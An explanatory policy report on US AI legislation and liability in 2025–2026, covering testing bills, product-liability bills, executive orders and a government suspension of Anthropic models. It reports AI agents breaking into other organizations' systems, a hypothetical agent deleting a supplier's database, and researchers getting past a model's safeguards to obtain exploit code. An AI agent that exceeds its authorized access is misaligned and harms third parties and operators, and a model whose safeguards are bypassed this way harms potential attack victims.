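Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 29 September 2025. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the evidence it needs to decide how to regulate AI. The senators had dropped their 2023 proposals on licensing, incident reporting and lawsuits, although Hawley co-sponsored a separate liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, that season.

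Section 3 covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, including someone who takes steps to start a training run. Deploying a system means making it available to anyone outside the developer's custody, including by publishing an open-source model.

The same section lists the "adverse AI incidents" that the tests should look for, including weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. The list also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which is much harder to test for in a laboratory. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover any system that "behaves contrary to its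 instruction", which every frontier model sometimes does. An evaluator would need a way to separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones, and the bill does not provide one.

Section 4 requires each developer to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. On request, the developer must give the department whatever it needs for the programme, which may include the system's code, training data, weights and interface software, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these requirements. The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation, and a developer that refuses to take part is liable even if it never deploys its system.

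At the minimum rate of $1 million a day, a full year of violation would cost $365 million. A company might still find that worth paying if the release earned more, but the bill sets no maximum. The Romney bill had instead capped the penalty at $1 million a day.

Section 5 gives the department 90 days to set up the programme. Its red teams must use methods at least as strong as those real attackers are likely to use to get around a model's safeguards. The programme should also arrange independent assessments where feasible. Developers would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testing identified.

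Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary must also send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and a suitable federal body, and outline how the government could monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing. A separate clause requires the programme to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If the department took the full 90 days to start, it would have nine months of test results for the first plan. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

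### Could a model fail and still go on sale?

Under the text of S. 2938, a developer could release a model that had tested badly. The bill bans deployment only if the developer has not taken part in the testing programme or has not handed over the required materials. It sets no pass mark and does not let the Energy Secretary prohibit a release because of a bad result. The programme develops "recommended" containment protocols, which developers have no duty to follow. The bill also directs the department to propose licensing requirements later, which would make little sense if it already created a licence.

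The company from the start of this report has a model that might help an amateur break into a water utility's network. Under S. 2938, it would submit the model, the government's red team might get past the safeguards in an afternoon, and the formal report would record that result. The company could then release the model without violating S. 2938, whereas the review office under the Romney bill could have forbidden the release.

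S. 2938 would therefore require testing but not federal approval. Press coverage often blurred this distinction. Nextgov's headline, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), describes a power that the bill lacks. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more accurately calls the bill "disclosure before deployment". MIRI supports the bill and wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, so it had good reason to welcome a stronger power if it had found one.

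The bill could work more like an approval rule in practice, because it does not define "participate in the program" and sets no deadline for the tests. The department could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished, or even until it has responded to the recommendations. Faced with a fine of at least $1 million a day, a cautious company might wait rather than go to court over the definition. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledges that the bill gives the department no formal power of regulatory oversight, but calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.

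If a released model injured someone, a bad report would also be strong evidence in a negligence case that the developer knew about the danger, which injured people usually struggle to prove. But much of the testing would be classified, and the bill does not require the department to publish its reports or give them to victims, so the public might never learn that a model had done badly.

### Objections and replies

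The most practical objection is that the weights could be stolen. A frontier model's weights are its developer's most valuable asset, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the Energy Department collected copies from every leading company, it would become a very attractive target for foreign spies. The bill has no clause on how the department must store the materials, who may see them or when it must delete them. Romney's bill did require both procedures to protect developers' sensitive information and cybersecurity standards for the developers themselves.

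Supporters can answer that the department has protected nuclear secrets for decades. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes the department's experience in national security research and high-performance computing. The bill also says that the materials "may include" weights, so the department could test a model on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. That protects the weights only if the department chooses to test this way, but Congress could pass a short amendment requiring it to do so wherever possible.

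The delay the bill would cause is harder to assess, because it depends on what "participate" means. If a developer only has to enrol and hand over materials, the bill would add little time. If the developer must wait for the test results, the lack of a deadline becomes a serious problem, especially since the bill provides no new money for testing. The White House was warning at the time that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help China compete, according to Biometric Update. Altman had moved in the same direction, telling senators in May 2025 that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his 2023 appearance.

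Hawley called the proposal "common-sense testing". That description fits the narrow reading, but it does not help a company decide whether to launch while tests are still under way. A deadline would help, as long as Congress also decided what happens when the department misses it. Romney's 90 days were an attempt to set a deadline, but did not settle what happens if it is missed.

Critics object to the 10²⁶ threshold because computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Biometric Update points out that better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a matching increase in training compute, so some dangerous systems may fall below the threshold. The threshold's advantage is that a company can calculate its training compute in advance. Under a test of dangerous capabilities, a company could not know whether it was covered until the model existed, and the results would be open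 to dispute.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only once a joint resolution approving it becomes law, which is about as hard as passing an ordinary bill. This prevents an official from extending the programme to thousands of small firms alone, but it also means that the threshold would probably lag years behind the technology. Biden's order had let the Commerce Secretary change the definition. It had also set a lower threshold for biological models, which S. 2938 did not adopt.

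Other critics thought the bill covered too little of a model's development and use. Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", because some dangers appear only in use. He wanted Congress to add reporting of harmful events, which Hawley and Blumenthal had themselves proposed in 2023. MIRI objected that the bill does not require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

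MIRI's criticism is largely right, but the bill is a little stronger than the criticism suggests. Developers must hand over materials on request whether or not they have deployed the system, so the Energy Secretary could ask for the weights of any system trained past the threshold, even if only the company's own staff were using it. But the Secretary would have to know that the system existed, and the bill does not require the developer to announce it.

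### The 99 to 1 vote

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wanted federal rules mainly to prevent a patchwork of state ones. The bill has no preemption clause, so states could still require more than the Energy Department if it passed. In February 2026, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as proposed.

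Cruz had already tried to restrict the states that summer. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but its rules limit such bills to taxing and spending. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. His version still set no federal safety standard to replace the state laws.

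The proposal split Republicans. Many governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their own laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had pressed Altman about Tennessee's songwriters at the 2023 hearing, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She then decided that the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 she proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

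The margin makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, so the vote doesn't measure how many senators oppose preemption in general. Some opponents would have accepted a shorter pause, or preemption in exchange for a federal standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the ten-year ban "too blunt" while urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release.

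The White House kept pressing for federal preemption of state AI laws. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that sought to counter those laws and a March 2026 framework that gave Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach. A president can tell the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court but cannot cancel them by executive order.

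That left Congress, which after July 2025 no longer seemed able to pass preemption through the budget process. Republicans needed Democratic support to get an ordinary preemption bill past a filibuster. Democrats who wanted federal safety rules could now ask for them in exchange for limiting the states, and the companies that most wanted a single national rule had a reason to accept some of those rules.

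## 2025 and 2026: bills that rely on liability after harm

Hawley and Durbin introduced S. 2937, the AI LEAD Act, on 29 September 2025, the same day Hawley introduced his testing bill with Blumenthal. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue after an AI product harmed them, but it would not require the developer to test the product before release.

### The case for acting after harm

A regulator reviewing an unreleased model has to predict what people will do with it, whereas a court examines an injury that has already happened. The judge can order the developer to hand over test results and internal messages, and experts can work out which safeguard failed. Relying on liability also means that officials don't delay models that turn out to be harmless.

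Liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which knows its model best, and it can work without a technical standard written in advance. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required radios and few tug companies supplied them, but the court decided that careful owners would have. A court could similarly hold an AI company liable for lacking a safeguard that no statute required and few companies used.

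The drawback is that a developer may not learn what the court expected until after the accident, when the missing precaution looks more obvious than it did before.

Few people in this debate want liability alone. Hawley argues for liability more forcefully than anyone else in Congress. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes the principle in his September 2026 op-ed, "if you break it, you pay for it", and his prediction that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train models. He also objects to letting AI companies help write their own regulations. But he sponsored the testing bill too, and Trahan, who drafted the CLAIM Act, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. The law professor Gabriel Weil comes closer to putting liability first, having argued in 2024 that tort law should be the centrepiece of AI governance.

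Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to regulate AI while Washington is gridlocked.

Other writers want neither stronger liability nor pre-market rules. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposed both of Hawley's bills and predicted that they would set back American AI and the economy. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared developer liability to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. It also warned that heavy penalties would slow the United States in its competition with China.

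The car comparison is reasonable when a criminal deliberately uses a model, as in the phishing campaign RedState describes. It doesn't fit when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to break into, because there is no criminal user to blame.

The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) objects mainly to private lawsuits, which it calls "vigilante actions" by for-profit lawyers. It says state law enforcement officers can already act against fraudulent, unfair or deceptive uses of AI. Relying on these officers avoids weak claims brought for a settlement, but victims must wait for an official to act, and a developer can be careless without deceiving anyone.

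### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether software is a product by declaring every AI system to be one. Its definition covers software that uses machine learning or other computational methods to make or help make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bill has no compute threshold, so a small company's hiring tool would fall under the same rules as a frontier model.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, an injured party could make four kinds of claim against a developer:

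- Defective design: the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, and this caused the harm.
- Failure to warn: the developer did not give adequate warning of a danger.
- Breach of express warranty: the system did not do what the developer had promised.
- Strict liability: the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been.

The bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would let any person or class of people sue, as well as state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. According to the National Law Review, the time limit is four years, and the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. Applying the law to past harms would compensate more victims but could not make developers more careful in those cases, because they had already made their decisions.

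A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool or a company that sells a service built on another firm's model. A deployer could be liable for unauthorized modifications or misuse. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the claimant could pursue the deployer, which gives businesses a reason to avoid AI suppliers that could not pay for an accident. This partly remedies the judgment-proof problem, but it would not help much with a catastrophe that bankrupted both companies.

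Contracts can undo such arrangements. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. U.S. Congress' *S. 2937* (2025) includes a title on unconscionable limits on liability.

The bill sets a floor for state law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict. A state could keep its own tort claims, and Congress could adopt both this bill and a testing regime.

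The sponsors had consumer harm in mind, especially harm to children. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after being exploited by a chatbot, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes the Transparency Coalition comparing AI with car brakes and aspirin. Product liability works fairly well for cases like the teenagers', because the family knows which product the child used and can often recover the conversation. The bill has no provision, such as compulsory insurance, for a disaster too large for a company to pay for.

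Blackburn proposed similar claims in March 2026 in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. It would also make design claims easier to prove. Claimants must often identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would waive that requirement if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable".

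### The RISE Act: protection in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill on 12 June 2025 that would instead limit some AI developers' liability. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would give them immunity from civil suits over errors their AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use it to serve clients.

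According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a developer would have to publish two documents to receive immunity. The first is a model card covering matters such as training data and evaluation methods, and the second is a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. The bill allows limited redactions to protect trade secrets.

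If a radiologist relies on an AI system that misses a tumour, the patient could sue the developer for a defective design under the AI LEAD Act. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had made the required disclosures would be immune, and the patient would have to sue the radiologist. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) justifies this on the grounds that professionals keep their duty to verify the system's output, and that disclosure helps them choose suitable tools.

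This makes sense when the professional can check the answer, as a lawyer can by looking up a citation from an AI system. A radiologist who uses the system because it detects patterns no human can see has no comparable check. The model card gives an average error rate, which does not show whether a particular scan is one of the errors. The developer could reduce the errors, but immunity would weaken its financial reason to do so. The disclosure requirement is also easy to meet, because a developer could apparently publish poor test results and still qualify for immunity.

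The RISE Act's protections concern claims over bad professional advice, so they would do little to shield a frontier developer from the claims that worry Hawley, such as a suit by a company whose servers an AI agent has wrecked.

### Hacking by AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with software tools, sometimes for hours without supervision. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, lawyers turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

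The Act does not fit these cases well. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no employee of either company told an agent to break in. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit of the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not pursue a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replied in the same article that only the first company this happens to can plausibly claim ignorance. He argued that after several incidents, developers know what their agents can do.

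Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incidents would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Lawyers disagree about that substitution. An employer is usually liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, but American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, in a Stanford white paper described by Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, argue that courts can still attribute an AI agent's conduct to a company, because they already infer intent from behavior and assign it to corporations, which have no minds.

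Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reads the existing law more broadly, suggesting that a provision on recklessly caused damage might cover a company that disabled a model's guardrails while leaving it connected to outside networks. But that provision applies only when the damage results from intentional access without authorization, so the prosecutor still has to prove that somebody intended to gain access. The Act also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, but it bars civil claims for negligent software design, the most natural complaint against a developer.

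Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

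The phrase "had reason to know" matters because developers control their own testing. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by never checking whether its agent could hack. But prosecutors could also use the phrase to charge a developer that was careless rather than malicious. Murphy wants company heads to face prison, while experts on a panel covered in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) warned against inferring criminal intent from an agent's unlawful act alone. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping the "reason to know" test for damages and requiring recklessness for prison.

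The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general act before harm occurs, by asking a court to block developers and operators who were attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence. They would still need evidence of a particular offence, so this power is much narrower than a general review before release.

Trahan released her proposal on 7 October 2026. Targeted News Service describes it as a discussion draft titled the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Trahan presented it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties need that help most because they have no contract with the developer.

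### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a trucking company uses an AI agent to settle disputed invoices. To settle one as quickly as possible, the agent tries to look in the records of the other party, a small parts supplier. It finds a password exposed online, enters the supplier's computers and deletes a database. The supplier, which has never dealt with the company that built the agent, spends $300,000 on repairs and loses $1.7 million in sales.

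The supplier first has to find out who caused the harm, which can be difficult. According to Mondaq, two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered in 2026 did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic reviewed its own records. If the developer doesn't disclose an intrusion, the supplier may never learn whom to sue.

In a negligence claim, the supplier must next show that the developer owed it a duty of care. Having no contract with the developer helps the supplier, because it never agreed to the developer's limits on liability. But courts are reluctant to make a careless company pay strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover lost income from the gas company, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The supplier would argue that deleting a database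 damages property, but courts have disagreed about whether it does.

Then the supplier must prove carelessness or, in a product claim, a defect. The break-in alone does not prove either. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI decision-making, like human decision-making, is imperfect and so will sometimes cause harm. An expert would have to explain what a reasonable developer would have done, which might include blocking agents from using passwords their operators had not given them. Evidence of whether the developer considered this would be in the developer's files, which the supplier could get only if its case survived an early motion to dismiss.

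A product claim also depends on the agent being a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother bring product claims over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that her claims concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling helps the supplier, but a trial court issued it at an early stage of the case, and other courts do not have to follow it.

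Causation may be the hardest part. The supplier must show that the missing safeguard would have stopped this particular intrusion. An agent may act differently each time it is given the same task, so rerunning it with the safeguard may not show what would have happened. Husch Blackwell's *Emerging Legal Challenges* points out that even an AI platform's creators may not understand how it works. The developer could also blame the trucking company for giving the agent too much freedom, and the supplier for leaving a password online. In many states, the supplier's own carelessness would reduce its damages.

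The supplier could prove part of its loss with repair invoices, but to prove the lost sales it would have to estimate what customers would have bought. If the agent had copied the database instead of deleting it, and nobody had yet misused the data, the supplier might struggle to show any loss.

The AI LEAD Act would help the supplier most in showing that the agent is a product, and under its strict liability claim the supplier would not have to prove carelessness. The Hawley–Murphy bill would help with intent, because the supplier would not need to find a person who meant to break in. Knowledge would also be easier to prove, since frontier developers test their models for hacking ability and often publish the results. Under either bill, the supplier would still have to trace the harm to the developer, and "reasonable safeguards" would still need a definition.

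The courts have begun to consider such questions. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) describes a suit against OpenAI by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology under California's hacking and unfair-competition laws. The agents hacked a company, not the nonprofit, so the nonprofit may have trouble showing that it has a right to sue. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

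### Weil's proposal for uninsurable catastrophe

Even a perfect version of the supplier's lawsuit would not deter a developer from risking a disaster it could never pay for. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tries to solve this. Under his proposal, courts would impose strict liability on developers of the most dangerous systems, as they do for blasting with explosives, and add punitive damages in smaller cases. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

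Punitive damages normally punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also use them to make a developer pay for a catastrophe it risked but did not cause. If a model causes a modest injury in a way that could have been far worse, the court would estimate the risk of the larger harm and increase the damages to account for it.

The earlier example of a $20 billion developer shows how this could work. The expected harm from its release was $100 million, but it expected to pay only $20 million. The other $80 million is beyond the reach of ordinary damages. Suppose the same weakness has a 5% chance of first causing a small incident. The punitive award that fills the gap is

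$80 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.6 billion.

The developer now expects to pay $100 million in total, so it buys the $50 million safeguard. Weil's own method is more refined, because he would set larger awards for the kinds of small accident whose prevention would do most to prevent the catastrophe.

This calculation works only if small incidents are common enough. If their probability falls below 0.4%, the required award exceeds $20 billion, which the developer cannot pay either. If no smaller accident precedes a catastrophe, courts have no earlier case in which to award the damages. Incidents like those of 2026 suggest that some dangers can be noticed before they cause a catastrophe, but nobody can assume that all of them will be.

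The court must also estimate the chance of something that has never happened, which is the same difficulty pre-market regulators face. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% when the true figure is 0.1%, the award falls to $160 million. The developer then expects to pay $28 million and skips the safeguard. Weil's supporters can reply that a court can study an actual incident and demand the developer's records, while a regulator acting before release has only tests. That is an advantage, though a jury may be worse than a specialist agency at using the information.

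The Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be lawful. If the small incident caused $10 million of damage, an award of $1.6 billion would be 160 times the compensation. In 1993 the Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by making the extra payment a civil penalty owed to the government, which would also prevent one plaintiff from collecting the $1.6 billion.

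Weil's strict liability would probably need legislation too. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law.

The insurance requirement would take effect earlier, because under Weil's plan a developer could not go ahead without a policy. The amount of cover would rise with the harm a model could cause. Insurers could therefore block a model by refusing to cover it, which makes the requirement a form of pre-market approval by private companies. Supporters can argue that an insurer has its own money at stake and loses business if it is too cautious. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They also would not offer unlimited cover, so the largest harms would remain uninsured.

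Keith reports that the panel discussed a proposal modelled on Price-Anderson, the nuclear insurance law. A shared pool would make a careful company pay for harm caused by a careless rival, and a liability cap like the nuclear one would weaken the incentive Weil wants to strengthen.

### How safety standards would change a lawsuit

Pre-market standards would make the supplier's case easier to decide. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. Elsewhere, the violation is evidence of negligence. If a federal rule said that agents must not use passwords their operators had not supplied, the supplier could point to the rule instead of paying experts to argue about what a reasonable developer would do. The supplier would still have to prove causation and loss.

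Rules that require actual safeguards would help victims much more than rules that require paperwork. If a developer failed to publish a safety framework, the supplier would struggle to show that publishing one would have saved its database. The supplier would have the same problem if the developer breached a duty to take part in federal testing, unless the supplier could prove that the tests would have found the weakness and that the developer would have fixed it.

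Florida's attorney general is trying to get such a standard through the courts. His suit against OpenAI and Altman seeks an order stopping the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would face something close to an approval rule, while its competitors would not. The judge would have to decide who the third party was and what guardrails were adequate, with less technical help than an agency would have.

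Standards can also protect developers. Following a safety rule is usually evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Some proposals would give compliance more weight. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state proposals with safe harbours for companies that follow practices such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) treats liability as a stick and immunity as a carrot lawmakers could offer in exchange for audits and disclosure.

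The value of that trade depends on what the company has to do. NIST's framework helps an organization manage risk but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for a model, so a developer could follow it and still release something dangerous. Complete immunity would then remove the threat of damages without replacing it with a safety requirement. A weaker defence would presume that a compliant developer had taken reasonable care, but let the victim rebut this by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard did not cover.

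Whether federal approval blocks state lawsuits depends on the wording of the statute, as two Supreme Court cases on medical products show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a patient hurt by a burst heart catheter could not bring state-law claims that the device was unsafe, because the FDA had approved the device after a detailed review and the medical device statute barred states from imposing different requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician sue over a drug injection that led to the loss of her arm, although the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The drug statute had no similar clause. If Congress created an approval process for frontier models, it would have to choose between these results, and developers would have good reason to accept strict review if it came with the protection Medtronic received.

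## Spring 2026: early government access and the Great American AI Act draft

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent the previous months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation and safety, and the administration considered FDA-style compulsory licensing.

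Mythos probably changed minds because the government already took the danger of hacking seriously. Officials also had a practical reason to want such a model early. The ability that helps an attacker break into a system also helps its owner find and fix the weakness, so defenders gain by getting the model first.

The White House shelved a draft order on early access after some of its own officials and the industry raised concerns about innovation, according to EY. President Trump postponed a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, then quietly signed a revised order less than two weeks later, on 2 June, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR calls the revision a minor win for the industry because it cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30.

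### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks developers for early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Training compute is not part of the definition, and a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. A developer can't calculate in advance whether its model is covered, but it can ask the government while the model is still under development. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

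Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' release and the public one, so a developer could apparently release the model to both on the same day.

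According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages early access but does not require it. A company that refuses faces no penalty. The order also does not specify what happens if the government's tests go badly. The company with the model that might help an amateur attack a water utility could decline to take part, or take part and release the model anyway.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This limits what officials can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, wrote that the industry still feared the voluntary system would later become mandatory. Officials had until 1 August to design the system, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote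 Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two models.

### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

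The government learned of the researchers' report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

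The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

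Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so someone might still have found a worse bypass.

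Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a letter that allows trusted organizations on a list to use the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

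Anthropic says the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick also confirmed the change. No AI statute required the government's approval, but Lutnick said in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

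### Was using the model an export?

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to particular parties in China. A restriction on every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

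The letter relied on two provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence use by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. It is an odd basis for shutting out British or Canadian users, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models. The second is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This clause fits better, but the Commerce Department could still use it only to control an export.

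When a customer in London sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model's weights do not. Export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

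The department could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country do not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

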